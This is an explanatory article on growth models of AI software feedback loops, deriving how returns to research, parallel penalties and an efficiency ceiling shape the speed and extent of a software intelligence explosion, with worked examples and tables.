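# Models of AI software feedback loops whose research returns fall toward an efficiency ceiling

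## What feedback loop do the models describe?

In an AI software feedback loop, AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Better software lets a fixed stock of computer chips do more research, which leads to even better software. But improvements tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists and AI researchers have built small growth models to work out which effect is stronger, how fast AI would improve if the loop took hold, and how far it could improve before software approached the best that the chips allow.

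### Software, hardware and efficiency

AI developers can make progress by using more computing hardware or by improving their software. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use "software" to mean every source of progress other than more computing power: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model), the tools and prompts around a model, and techniques that let it reason for longer before it answers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, single out software as a possible source of especially rapid progress because a better algorithm can run on chips that a company already owns, while additional hardware has to be manufactured.

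Researchers usually report software progress as a gain in efficiency, which can mean three different things. Training efficiency doubles when a model of the same ability can be trained with half the computation. Runtime efficiency doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of a finished model. The third, which the feedback models need, is the amount of useful research labour that a fixed stock of chips yields.

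Training and runtime efficiency are the easier ones to measure. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that image-recognition systems needed 18 times less computation to run in 2017 than in 2012 for the same results, and 44 times less to train in 2019 than in 2012. For language models, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. The two measures can improve at different rates. If a new method gives the same performance from a model half the size, each copy takes half as much computation to run, but training takes only a quarter as much, because the smaller model also needs about half the data.

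Tom Davidson's 2023 Open Philanthropy report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, combines algorithms and hardware in a single quantity called effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If one unit of computation with 2025 software does the work of ten units with 2020 software, effective compute has risen tenfold on the same chips.

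The software level, S, measures research labour. Davidson and Houlden count it in parallel copies, so S doubles when the same hardware can run twice as many copies of the AI systems that do the research. Many improvements instead make each copy faster or more capable. Such an improvement counts as one doubling of S if it speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would.

### A loop with diminishing returns

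Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with an imaginary AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers because the easy ideas have gone, the two copies need three months to write them. The doubling after that takes eighteen papers, which four copies write in four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the number of copies keeps growing. If the second doubling takes only three papers instead, two copies write them in a month and a half. If the requirement keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed per doubling grows more slowly than the number of copies, which doubles each time.

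The mathematician I. J. Good described such a loop long before anyone modelled it. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The idea that diminishing returns could prevent such an explosion came from economics. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, supplied the framework that later models adapt. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter first circulated in 2017, used such a framework to model AI as a researcher and found conditions under which growth becomes infinite in finite time. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy simulated software, hardware and spending together as AI gradually took over more tasks.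 Eth and Davidson modelled software alone, with hardware fixed. Davidson and Houlden then produced the standard model of a loop with a ceiling by adding an upper limit on software and calculating how quickly software would approach it.

Jones wanted to explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Earlier models of research-driven growth implied that more researchers would mean permanently faster growth. Jones's model instead lets ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so a constant research workforce makes slower and slower progress, and only a growing workforce can keep growth steady. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because research inside the model produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on how fast the research workforce grows, which is set outside the model. Growth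 in the number of human researchers ultimately depends on population growth, whereas the effective number of AI researchers grows with the software that they themselves improve. With AI researchers, growth therefore speeds up or slows down, except in one exactly balanced case where it stays steady.

### The law of motion

Davidson and Houlden write the loop as three equations.

dS/dt = a R^λ S^(1−β)

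R = (bL)^α (cC)^(1−α)

L = d × S

The first equation gives the rate at which software improves as a function of research input R and the current software level. The second combines two inputs to research: cognitive labour L, which produces ideas, and the hardware C used to run experiments that test them. The third closes the loop by making labour proportional to the software level once AI does all the research. The constants a, b, c and d (not the d in dS/dt) set the units and the starting speed but do not affect the shape of growth.

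The exponent λ represents the penalty for parallel work. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, and some steps have to wait for others, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ were 1, doubling the research input would double the improvement per month. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6, so doubling the input produces about 1.5 times the improvement (2^0.6).

Labour's share in research input is α. Davidson and Houlden set it to 0.5, which gives labour and experiments equal weight, so doubling labour while the hardware for experiments stays the same raises R by a factor of about 1.4. The equation has a Cobb-Douglas form, which relies on the strong assumption that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of experiments, though with diminishing returns. They flag this assumption as important, and a model in which experiments are indispensable can behave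 quite differently.

The last exponent, β, is the rate at which improvements get harder to find. When β is zero, improvement is proportional to S, so a constant research input gives steady exponential growth. This is a natural baseline because a good idea tends to improve software by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. When β is 0.25, the value that Davidson and Houlden's median estimates imply, each doubling of S cuts the percentage gain from the same research input by about 16%.

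Eth and Davidson argue partly from theory that difficulty rises by a constant proportion with each doubling, since researchers find the easier ideas first and problems vary in difficulty over many orders of magnitude. They also argue from other technologies. The costs of transistors and solar panels, for example, fell over decades by a steady proportion with each doubling of cumulative production. Production is rather different from research, and Eth and Davidson concede that the evidence is indirect. They name this formulation as one of the likelier places for a mistake that could overturn their analysis.

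Three substitutions give the growth rate. Putting L = d × S into the second equation, and the result into the first, yields

dS/dt = a (b × d × S)^(λα) (cC)^(λ(1−α)) S^(1−β).

Hardware does not change, so everything apart from the powers of S is a constant, which we can call K. Collecting the powers leaves

dS/dt = K S^(1 + λα − β),

and dividing both sides by S turns the speed into a growth rate:

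(1/S) dS/dt = K S^(λα − β).

The exponents λ and α now appear only as a product, which Davidson and Houlden call p. It is the labour elasticity of the pace of progress, so a sudden doubling of research labour multiplies the pace by 2^p. The pace is the number of software doublings per unit of time, which equals the growth rate divided by the natural logarithm of 2. If λ is 0.6 and α is 0.5, p is 0.3, so doubling the AI workforce overnight would speed up progress by about 23%. The growth rate of software is proportional to S^(p−β).

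Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.3, or 1.23, because of the extra labour, and by 2^(−0.25), or 0.84, because further ideas are harder to find. The net factor is 1.035, so with these numbers progress speeds up slightly with each doubling.

### Returns to research

The pace rises if the returns to research, r = p/β, are above 1. The numbers above give r = 0.3/0.25 = 1.2. In the standard model, r falls as software nears its limit, so 1.2 is only the starting value.

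Davidson and Houlden also describe r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Two hundred people working for a year add twice as much to cumulative effort as one hundred do. This description fits r = p/β, as a simple case shows. If research labour grows at a steady rate n while hardware stays fixed, the additional labour raises the pace of software progress at the rate p × n. If software grows at a rate g, rising difficulty lowers that pace at the rate β × g. Software's growth rate settles where the two effects cancel, at g = (p/β) × n, so software grows r times as fast as labour. Cumulative effort on this path also grows at the rate n, so each doubling of it brings r doublings of software. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the record of human research, before AI has automated anything.

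The exponent p − β equals p(1 − 1/r), so r alone determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, while p affects how sharply it does so. Eth and Davidson's illustrations leave out the parallel penalty and the need for experiments, which amounts to setting p to 1. If r is 0.7, each doubling then takes 35% longer than the one before. With the same r and a p of 0.3, each doubling takes only 9% longer. In the example of the AI that writes papers, p is also 1, and the two cases correspond to r values of about 0.63 and about 1.7.

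Papers define r differently, so their estimates may not be directly comparable. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, uses a simpler law of motion in which labour is the only input. Its r is λ/β, with no α. Davidson and Houlden's exponents would give 2.4 under that definition, twice their 1.2. Epoch AI adds that a model without experiments overstates the case for runaway software progress if experiments matter and better software does not greatly reduce the compute they need.

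Aghion and colleagues reach the same threshold with a single equation for self-improving AI, dA/dt = A^(1+φ), where A is the level of intelligence and φ corresponds to p − β. Growth is explosive only if φ is positive. They doubt that φ must be positive, and compare research to fishing, where AI may be a better fisherman but the number of fish in the pond doesn't change. In the law of motion, L corresponds to the fishermen and β to the pond. Cunningham and colleagues instead add up two feedback effects. Existing software contributes to further improvement directly, with a strength of 1 − β, and through the AI labour it provides, with a strength of p. Growth accelerates only if the sum is above 1. With the numbers used here, the sum is 0.75 + 0.30 = 1.05, again just above the threshold.

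### What the models hold fixed

Time in the models starts at full automation, when AI does every research task at an AI company. Forethought, the research organisation that published both 2025 papers, calls such systems ASARA, for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". Full automation justifies setting labour proportional to software. As long as people still do some essential part of the work, better software adds less to research, because the human part slows down the rest.

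Full automation is a vague milestone, since a company might replace its staff with a few slightly better systems or with a million much better ones. Davidson and Houlden use a more specific milestone, AI that could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. In a simple calculation with the exponents above, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8, while thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 5.5, because speed does not incur the parallel penalty.

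Hardware stays constant from then on, both for running AI researchers and for their experiments. Hardly anyone expects this to happen. Davidson and Houlden call the assumption conservative, since more chips would bring additional progress. It isolates the question of whether software alone could sustain an acceleration. The answer matters for policy because many proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips, and rapid progress on existing hardware would soon make them outdated.

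Davidson and Houlden also leave out human delays. In their scenario, nobody pauses the work to understand a new system, check its safety or assess legal risk. They assume that each doubling of effective compute keeps improving AI by as much as it has in recent years. The resulting speeds depend on both assumptions and would change if companies decided to slow down.

### One number for all of software

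Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that S is abstract, a single number for how good AI systems are at AI research. They do not model particular abilities, or whether progress comes from new algorithms or from better training data. The number also combines the quantity of AI researchers with their speed and quality. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom they cite, guesses that a millionfold rise in effective compute might bring a thousand times more copies, each four times as fast and significantly more capable. Converting this to a value of S requires deciding how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth, and there may be no good answer if the better researcher has ideas that no number of ordinary ones would have.

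That judgement has a large effect on the results. Davidson and Houlden start from estimates that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. They shorten this to six months to allow for improvements made after the main training run, then halve it to three because better training increases ability, which they consider more valuable than additional copies. Half of the recent pace they assume for S therefore comes from the exchange rate between ability and number of copies. Eth and Davidson admit that the unit is murky before full automation.

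S measures only skill at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI code, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and point out that narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones. They also separate algorithmic efficiency from capabilities, because if there were a hard ceiling on what models can do, efficiency might keep improving at an accelerating rate while capabilities hardly improved.

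## What happens if returns to research never fall?

The simplest version of the feedback model keeps r constant. Each doubling of software then changes the pace of progress by the same factor, however much software has already improved. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall eventually, to zero at the fundamental limits, so constant returns can only be an approximation. But with r constant the equation has an exact solution, which serves as a baseline for the models with a ceiling.

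### Three kinds of growth

The exponent p − β in the growth rate of software is the acceleration exponent, x. It gives the number of times the pace doubles each time software doubles. If x is 0.18, for example, each doubling of software multiplies the pace by 2^0.18, or 1.13. Setting S to 1 at the start and writing g0 for the initial growth rate turns the law of motion into

dS/dt = g0 S^(1+x).

To solve it, put everything that contains S on one side,

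S^(−1−x) dS = g0 dt,

and integrate both sides from the start to time t. This gives

(1 − S^(−x)) / x = g0 t,

which rearranges to

S(t) = (1 − x g0 t)^(−1/x).

Since x equals p(1 − 1/r), it is negative when r is below 1, zero when r is 1, and positive when r is above 1. Each case produces a different kind of growth.

If r is below 1, the bracket grows steadily with time, and software follows a power law. With r = 0.7 and p = 0.3, x is about −0.13 and software ends up growing roughly as t^7.8. Progress never stops and can be fast for a while, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is 0.9 and software initially doubles every three days. Software then doubles about 30 times in the first year, which they equate to five years of progress at the early-2025 rate, but the second year's progress equals only about a year and a half at that rate.

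If r is exactly 1, the solution becomes S = e^(g0 t), and software doubles at regular intervals. There is no obvious reason for r to have this value. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep progress close to exponential anyway by adding barriers when it seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the Covid pandemic.

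If r is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at time 1/(x g0), when S becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, in which doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Epoch AI states the same threshold for its simpler, labour-only model, in which software diverges in finite time if and only if the model's version of r is above 1.

### A worked example

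Suppose that software doubled every three months before automation, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and that full automation immediately makes progress eight times as fast, so the initial speed-up, f, is 8. A doubling then takes 3/8 = 0.375 months, so v0, the pace when the loop starts, is about 2.67 doublings a month. Multiplying v0 by the natural logarithm of 2 gives a g0 of about 1.85 per month.

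If p is 0.3 and r is 2.5, x is 0.3 × (1 − 1/2.5) = 0.18, and the formula reaches infinity after 1/(0.18 × 1.85), or about 3.0 months. If r is 1.2, x is 0.05 and it takes about 10.8 months. The table shows how many times software has doubled by various dates, with the same p and initial pace throughout.

| r | x | 1 month | 2 months | 2.9 months | 6 months | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
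| 0.7 | −0.13 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.9 | never |
| 1 | 0 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 16.0 | never |
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 23.3 | 10.8 months |
| 2.5 | 0.18 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 26.8 | – | 3.0 months |

After one month, the fastest case is less than one doubling ahead of the slowest, because most of the progress comes from the initial speed-up and r has had little time to affect the pace. Even with an r of 0.7, software doubles about 15 times in the first year, compared with four times a year before automation.

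In the hyperbolic cases, software doubles another 1/x times each time the remaining time to the blow-up halves. With an r of 2.5, that is 5.6 doublings, so software improves 47-fold in the first month and a half, another 47-fold in the next three weeks or so, and so on. With an r of 1.2, the blow-up is much further away, but each halving brings 20 doublings, so software has already improved about a millionfold by the halfway point.

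Adding up the doubling times gives nearly the same dates. In Eth and Davidson's example of the AI that writes papers, the first doubling takes two months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. The doubling times (2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on) form a geometric series, whose sum is the first term divided by one minus the ratio, or 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months. If the ratio were 1 or more, the sum would be infinite and there would be no blow-up.

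With an r of 2.5 and a p of 0.3, the first doubling takes 0.375 months and the ratio is 2^(−0.18), or 0.883. The series sums to about 3.2 months, slightly more than the 3.0 from the exact solution, because it assumes that the pace stays constant during each doubling and jumps at the end. In the exact solution the pace also rises within each doubling, so each one is about 6% shorter than in the series, and the first takes 0.353 months.

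The blow-up date is most sensitive to r when r is just above 1. Lowering r from 1.2 to 1.1 delays the blow-up from 10.8 months to almost 20, and at 1.05 it takes about 38 months. Raising r from 2.5 to infinity, where ideas do not get harder to find, only brings the date forward from 3.0 months to 1.8. Halving the initial speed-up, f, from 8 to 4 doubles all of these times.

Changing p while r stays the same can also make a large difference. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which r is 3 and the first doubling takes a month. With their p of 1, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and the whole series adds up to about 81 days. With a p of 0.3, it would add up to about 232 days. They acknowledge that including the parallel penalty would bring every path closer to the exponential one.

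### A more general test for acceleration

The exact solution requires constant exponents, but Cunningham and colleagues use a test for accelerating progress that works at any given moment without them. The test uses an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Software improves by dS/dt per unit of time, and progress accelerates if the total elasticity of dS/dt with respect to the software level S is above one.

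The threshold is one because the growth rate is the improvement per unit of time divided by the software level. When software gets 1% better, the growth rate rises only if improvement per unit of time increases by more than 1%. If it increases by exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if it increases by less, the growth rate falls.

To find the total elasticity, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each route by which better software affects further improvement, then add the products. In the law of motion, the direct route has a strength of 1 − β, and the route through AI labour and research input has a strength of 1 × α × λ, or p.

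The total is 1 − β + p, which equals 1 + x. It is above one exactly when p is greater than β, and therefore when r is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues also rearrange their test into a product, by subtracting the direct effect from both sides and dividing by what remains on the right. For the law of motion this gives

(λ/β) × α × 1 > 1.

The left-hand side is r. The first factor measures the returns to research input as a whole, and the other two measure how strongly that input responds to better software. This form is convenient because researchers can estimate the first factor from historical growth rates and then ask separately how much AI adds to research.

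Aghion and colleagues state the condition as φ > 0, which looks different mainly because they write the equation differently. In their equation for self-improving AI, φ is the same as x. They obtain the same blow-up date, 1/(φA0^φ), where A0 is the initial level of intelligence.

They also give the condition φ > 0 for a model of fully automated research, dA/dt = K A^φ, in which machines K do all the work. In that model, φ is only the direct effect of existing ideas on the discovery of new ones, which is 1 − β in the law of motion, so the condition means that β is below 1. This is enough in their model because p is 1, meaning that doubling the machines doubles the rate of discovery. If p were 0.3, β would have to be below 0.3. With a β of 0.5, φ would then still be positive, but progress would slow down.

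A third condition in the same chapter resembles r more closely. It applies when machines do only some of the tasks in research and in the production of goods. Growth explodes if the product of two factors is greater than one. The first is the percentage by which capital ends up growing for each 1% growth in ideas. The second is the automated share of research tasks divided by the rate at which ideas get harder to find. In the software loop, AI workers take the place of capital and increase one for one with software, so the first factor is 1 and the second is p/β. The product is r again. (Phil Trammell, an economist, found an error in the last step of the published proof and supplied a correct one.)

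The condition is more complicated when several things grow at once, for example when AI also improves chips or earns money to buy more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a general version in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. In their version, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

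### Acceleration without infinity

Passing the test at one moment does not guarantee that progress will keep accelerating, since the elasticities may change. Even permanent acceleration need not lead to infinity in finite time. Suppose software's growth rate were 1 + ln S. It would rise with every improvement, so the total elasticity would always be above one. But the solution is S = e^(e^t − 1), which is finite at every date. The total elasticity keeps falling towards one, and the growth rate rises too slowly for S to become infinite in finite time.

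Aghion and colleagues call growth of this kind, whose rate rises without limit but stays finite, a Type I explosion. A Type II explosion reaches infinity at a finite date. If r is constant and above 1, the total elasticity stays a fixed distance above 1, so the explosion is always Type II. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction between "self-sustaining acceleration" and an "intelligence explosion", and reserve the second term for infinity in finite time. Eth and Davidson use the term more loosely, speaking of a software intelligence explosion whenever r is above 1 and progress speeds up, even though they expect limits to end it.

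### Why the blow-up cannot be literal

With an r of 2.5, the formula puts the hundredth doubling of software about 30 seconds before the blow-up. Software would by then be doubling about every four seconds. No research process could work that fast, since someone or something has to devise, test and install each improvement. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth cannot reach infinity unless the time needed to go around the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero.

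Eth and Davidson give two physical reasons why the acceleration has to end. First, signals take time to travel through hardware, and software cannot improve faster than the hardware can implement the changes. Second, a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite, though extremely large, number of distinct algorithms. One of them must be the best, which limits how capable software can become. They add that progress may run into other limits long before these.

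Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, take the same view of the economy as a whole. Physics rules out both infinite output and eternal exponential growth. But they think AI could make growth look explosive for some time, until land, energy or another scarce input limits it.

A hyperbola can describe software progress in the same limited way. With an r of 2.5, the first ten doublings take about 2.1 months and make software roughly a thousand times better. By then, software is doubling about every three days, which is extremely fast but does not obviously break any physical law. If r has hardly changed by that point, the formula describes those ten doublings well, even though its date for the hundredth is meaningless. The faster r falls as software improves, the fewer doublings the formula describes well.

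## How is the fall in returns near the ceiling modelled?

In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls as software improves and reaches zero at an efficiency ceiling, the software level at which no algorithm could get more useful work out of the same hardware. They call this ceiling the "effective limits" of software. For example, no algorithm will ever give a basic calculator the cognitive performance of a top human expert.

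### Upward and downward limits

A better training method lets a company train a more capable model with the same computation, or an equally capable model with less. Davidson and Houlden describe the room for progress in these two directions as the limits "upwards" and "downwards".

They think there could be much less room downwards, because reducing the computation eventually runs into hard limits. For example, nobody could train an AI with general human-level ability using only the computation that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, needs for a single forward pass, the calculation that produces one word or part of a word. They therefore use the upward limit as their ceiling. This fits a scenario with fixed hardware, in which a company would presumably keep using all its chips.

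Most past progress has been measured downwards, as the fall in the training needed to reach an ability that older models already had. The training needed to match GPT-2, for instance, fell 700-fold. In the online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, a reader pointed out that such figures may understate the room for upward gains, in which the same computation produces a more capable model. Davidson agreed that this weakened one of the paper's arguments against a very distant ceiling, and knew of no data on upward gains. One way to measure them would be to train the best possible model today with the computation that GPT-2 used, then extrapolate from older models how much computation the methods of GPT-2's time would have needed to match it.

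### A straight-line decline

Let s be the number of times software has doubled since full automation, and N the number of doublings between full automation and the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden subtract the same amount from r after every doubling, and choose that amount so that r is zero when s reaches N. This gives

r(s) = r0 (1 − s/N).

The rate of decline, k, is r0/N, where r0 is the starting returns and N is the number of doublings to the ceiling. Suppose that r0 is 1.2 and the ceiling is 40 doublings away (a round number for illustration), so software can improve about a trillionfold. Each doubling then lowers r by 0.03. After 20 doublings r has halved to 0.6, although software is only a million times better and could still improve another millionfold. "Halfway" in this model always means halfway in doublings.

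The ceiling is the same when starting returns are higher. If r0 were 2.4, r would fall by 0.06 per doubling and still reach zero at the ceiling.

Since r is also the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research effort, each doubling of effort closes the same fraction of the remaining distance to the ceiling, again measured in software doublings. In the example, that fraction is about 3%, so it takes about 23 doublings of cumulative effort to get halfway to the ceiling and about 77 to get 90% of the way.

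### The algorithm

Davidson describes the whole model as "literally four lines of code". Writing D for the current doubling time, t for the time since full automation and i for the number of doublings so far, the lines are

S(i+1) = 2 × S(i)

t(i+1) = t(i) + D(i)

D(i+1) = D(i) × 2^(p(1/r(i) − 1))

r(i+1) = r(i) − r0/N.

The first line doubles the software level, and the second adds the time this took. The third calculates the next doubling time. It uses the same rule as the model with constant returns, in which each doubling of software doubles the pace p(1 − 1/r) times. The last line lowers r. The user must supply r0, p, N and the first doubling time.

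At the starting pace from the earlier worked example, the first doubling takes 0.375 months, or 11.4 days. If p is 0.3, r0 is 1.2 and N is 40, the exponent in the third line is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05. Multiplying 11.4 days by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, gives 11.0 days for the second doubling. The last line then lowers r to 1.17. For the third doubling, the exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.17 − 1) = −0.044, so the doubling time shrinks by a slightly smaller percentage, to 10.7 days. The table continues the calculation.

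| Doublings so far | Day | r | Next doubling takes (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 1.17 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 1.14 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 33.1 | 1.11 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 43.6 | 1.08 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 53.8 | 1.05 | 10.1 |
| 6 | 63.8 | 1.02 | 9.96 |
| 7 | 73.8 | 0.99 | 9.92 |
| 8 | 83.7 | 0.96 | 9.94 |

The doubling time falls until r drops below 1, then rises. The acceleration is weak throughout because r starts only slightly above 1.

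### A formula for the pace

Davidson and Houlden run these steps on a computer. If r falls continuously instead of in steps, their rule also gives an exact formula for the pace, v, which is derived here.

Each doubling of software doubles the pace p(1 − 1/r) times, so the slope of log2 v against s is

d(log2 v)/ds = p − p/r(s).

Substituting the straight line for r(s) gives

d(log2 v)/ds = p − (p/r0) / (1 − s/N).

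Integrating from 0 to s, with v0 as the pace at the start, yields

log2(v/v0) = ps + (pN/r0) ln(1 − s/N),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Raising 2 to the power of each side turns the sum into a product:

v/v0 = 2^(ps) × (1 − s/N)^(pN ln 2/r0).

The first factor, 2^(ps), represents the feedback. Software that has doubled s times supplies 2^s times as much research labour, which multiplies the pace by this factor. The formula would need no other factor if ideas never got harder to find. The second factor represents exhaustion, and falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the ceiling as researchers use up the remaining improvements.

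This table gives both factors and the corresponding value of β for the same example, in which the exponent of the second factor is 6.9.

| Doublings so far | r | β | Feedback factor | Exhaustion factor | Pace relative to v0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 8 | 0.14 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 64 | 0.0082 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 1 | 512 | 0.000067 | 0.034 |
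| 36 | 0.12 | 2.5 | 1,783 | 0.00000012 | 0.0002 |

Whatever the inputs, the exhaustion factor must eventually outweigh the feedback factor, because the feedback factor cannot exceed 2^(pN), which is 4,096 here, while the exhaustion factor falls to zero. The pace drops far below its starting value well before software reaches the ceiling. After 30 doublings, a single doubling takes about eleven months.

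If N is very large, the exhaustion factor is close to 2^(−ps/r0), and the formula becomes the one for constant returns. Comparing the two therefore shows how long the hyperbola remains a good approximation. With an r0 of 2.5, a p of 0.3 and the ceiling again 40 doublings away, the pace after ten doublings is 3.1 times v0, compared with 3.5 times if r stays at 2.5. The ten doublings take 2.2 months instead of 2.1. The difference is much larger after 20 doublings, when the pace is 6.4 times v0 instead of 12.1 times.

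Forecasts that assume constant returns are therefore most likely to be wrong when they cover many doublings of software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that, if r stays at those levels and no other bottleneck emerges, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. If p is 0.3 and r stays at 1.9, a tenfold rise takes about 23 doublings. But if the ceiling is 40 doublings away, r would fall from 1.9 to 0.8 over those 23 doublings, and progress would already be slowing after a peak of about three times its starting pace. If r stays at 1.2, the tenfold rise takes 66 doublings, which is more than the 40 available before the ceiling.

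### What happens to the difficulty of ideas

Since r equals p/β, a fall in r means that p falls, β rises, or both. The algorithm keeps p fixed, so the whole change has to come from β:

β(s) = (p/r0) / (1 − s/N).

With the median values of p and r0, β is 0.25 at the start, 0.5 halfway to the ceiling and 2.5 nine tenths of the way there. It keeps rising without limit as software approaches the ceiling. Each doubling of software reduces the percentage gain from the same research input by 16% when β is 0.25, 29% when it is 0.5 and 82% when it is 2.5.

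A falling r stops progress only if it falls because β rises, making improvements impossibly hard to find. If p fell to zero instead while β stayed at 0.25, r would still reach zero at the supposed ceiling, because additional labour would no longer help. But the acceleration exponent, p − β, would fall only to −0.25. Each doubling would take about 19% longer than the last, and software would keep improving past the ceiling because experiments on the fixed hardware would still yield improvements.

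The algorithm also applies each new value of β only to the next doubling. Inserting the current β into the earlier growth equation, where the growth rate is proportional to S^(p−β), would treat all previous doublings as though they had been just as hard as the next one. In the example, the pace after 20 doublings would then be a sixteenth of v0 instead of about half.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the same kind of law of motion but keeps β constant at every level of technology, and its model has no ceiling. The model separates two effects of better AI: AI can do a larger share of research tasks, and it gets more research out of each unit of computation on the tasks it can already do. Each effect has its own returns, and in the long run the smaller of the two determines whether progress accelerates. Tadepalli uses the term "software intelligence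 explosion" only for progress that continues to accelerate as technology improves without limit.

Under Davidson and Houlden's rule, no starting value of r could meet this definition, because r always falls below 1 before software reaches the ceiling. An acceleration that faded after 20 doublings would not count, even though it would make software a million times better. In Tadepalli's framework, a ceiling on efficiency alone would also end the acceleration, however quickly AI learned to do the remaining tasks. Returns on the efficiency side would be zero once a fixed stock of chips could supply no more research labour, and only the smaller of the two returns matters.

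### Does software ever reach the ceiling?

Software slows down as it approaches the ceiling, but it could still get there at a finite date if it did not slow down too much. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord adds up the time needed for each small gain to find out whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date. The same method works with the ceiling in place of infinity. A small gain ds takes a time of ds/v, so the total time to the ceiling is

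T = (1/v0) ∫ 2^(−ps) (1 − s/N)^(−m) ds,

with s running from 0 to N and m short for pN ln 2/r0, the exponent of the exhaustion factor. Close to the ceiling the first term in the integral hardly changes, so whether the total is finite depends on the second. The integral is finite only if m is below 1, which is the same as

N < r0/(p ln 2).

If r0 is 1.2 and p is 0.3, the ceiling would have to be less than 5.8 doublings away, leaving room for only about a 55-fold improvement. Even if r0 is 3.6 and p is 0.15, the most favourable values in Davidson and Houlden's ranges, the ceiling would have to be within about 35 doublings.

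If m is 1 or more, software keeps getting closer to the ceiling but never reaches it. In the example with 40 doublings, m is 6.9. Under the formula, the first 20 doublings take about eight months, the first 30 take about three years, and the first 36 take more than a century. Very close to the ceiling, each halving of the remaining distance takes about 60 times as long as the one before.

The four-line algorithm, by contrast, always completes the last doubling in a finite time, because it calculates each doubling time from the previous value of r, which is still above zero. With the same inputs, however, the last doubling alone takes about 70,000 years. For practical purposes, software in this model approaches the ceiling but does not reach it, and most of the last few doublings take too long to matter.

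### Why a straight line?

Davidson and Houlden let r fall mainly because it must be zero at the ceiling, where more research effort cannot produce any further improvement. They also note that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than they have in software, and software may come to resemble the average field. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

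These reasons support a decline, but not specifically a straight-line one. A decline by a constant amount per doubling is simple, ends at the right place, and needs no extra parameter to describe its shape.

The rule affects the starting value of r as well as what happens afterwards. Davidson and Houlden estimate an r of about 1.7 for current software. They assume that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limits, so r falls by 0.17 for each order of magnitude of progress. About three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030 would lower r by 0.5, which gives their median of 1.2. If returns are not falling in this way, the adjustment is wrong and the loop could start with a noticeably higher r.

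They write that the assumption "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might fall much faster while software is still far from the ceiling, for example because many of the remaining improvements require experiments too large for the available hardware. Or returns might stay close to their current level until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling. In the example, r would then stay at about 1.2 for more than 36 doublings, instead of dropping below 1 after seven.

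## What fixes the total gain, the peak speed and the duration?

The exact expression for the pace also shows when progress peaks, how fast it becomes and how far software improves, which Davidson and Houlden find by simulation. The formulas derived here use u for s/N, the share of the distance to the ceiling that software has covered. This simplifies the expression to

log2(v/v0) = pN × [u + ln(1 − u)/r0].

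The left-hand side is the number of times the pace has doubled since the start. The bracket depends only on r0 and u, so r0 alone determines the share of the distance at which the pace stops rising. The product pN determines the size of the rise and fall.

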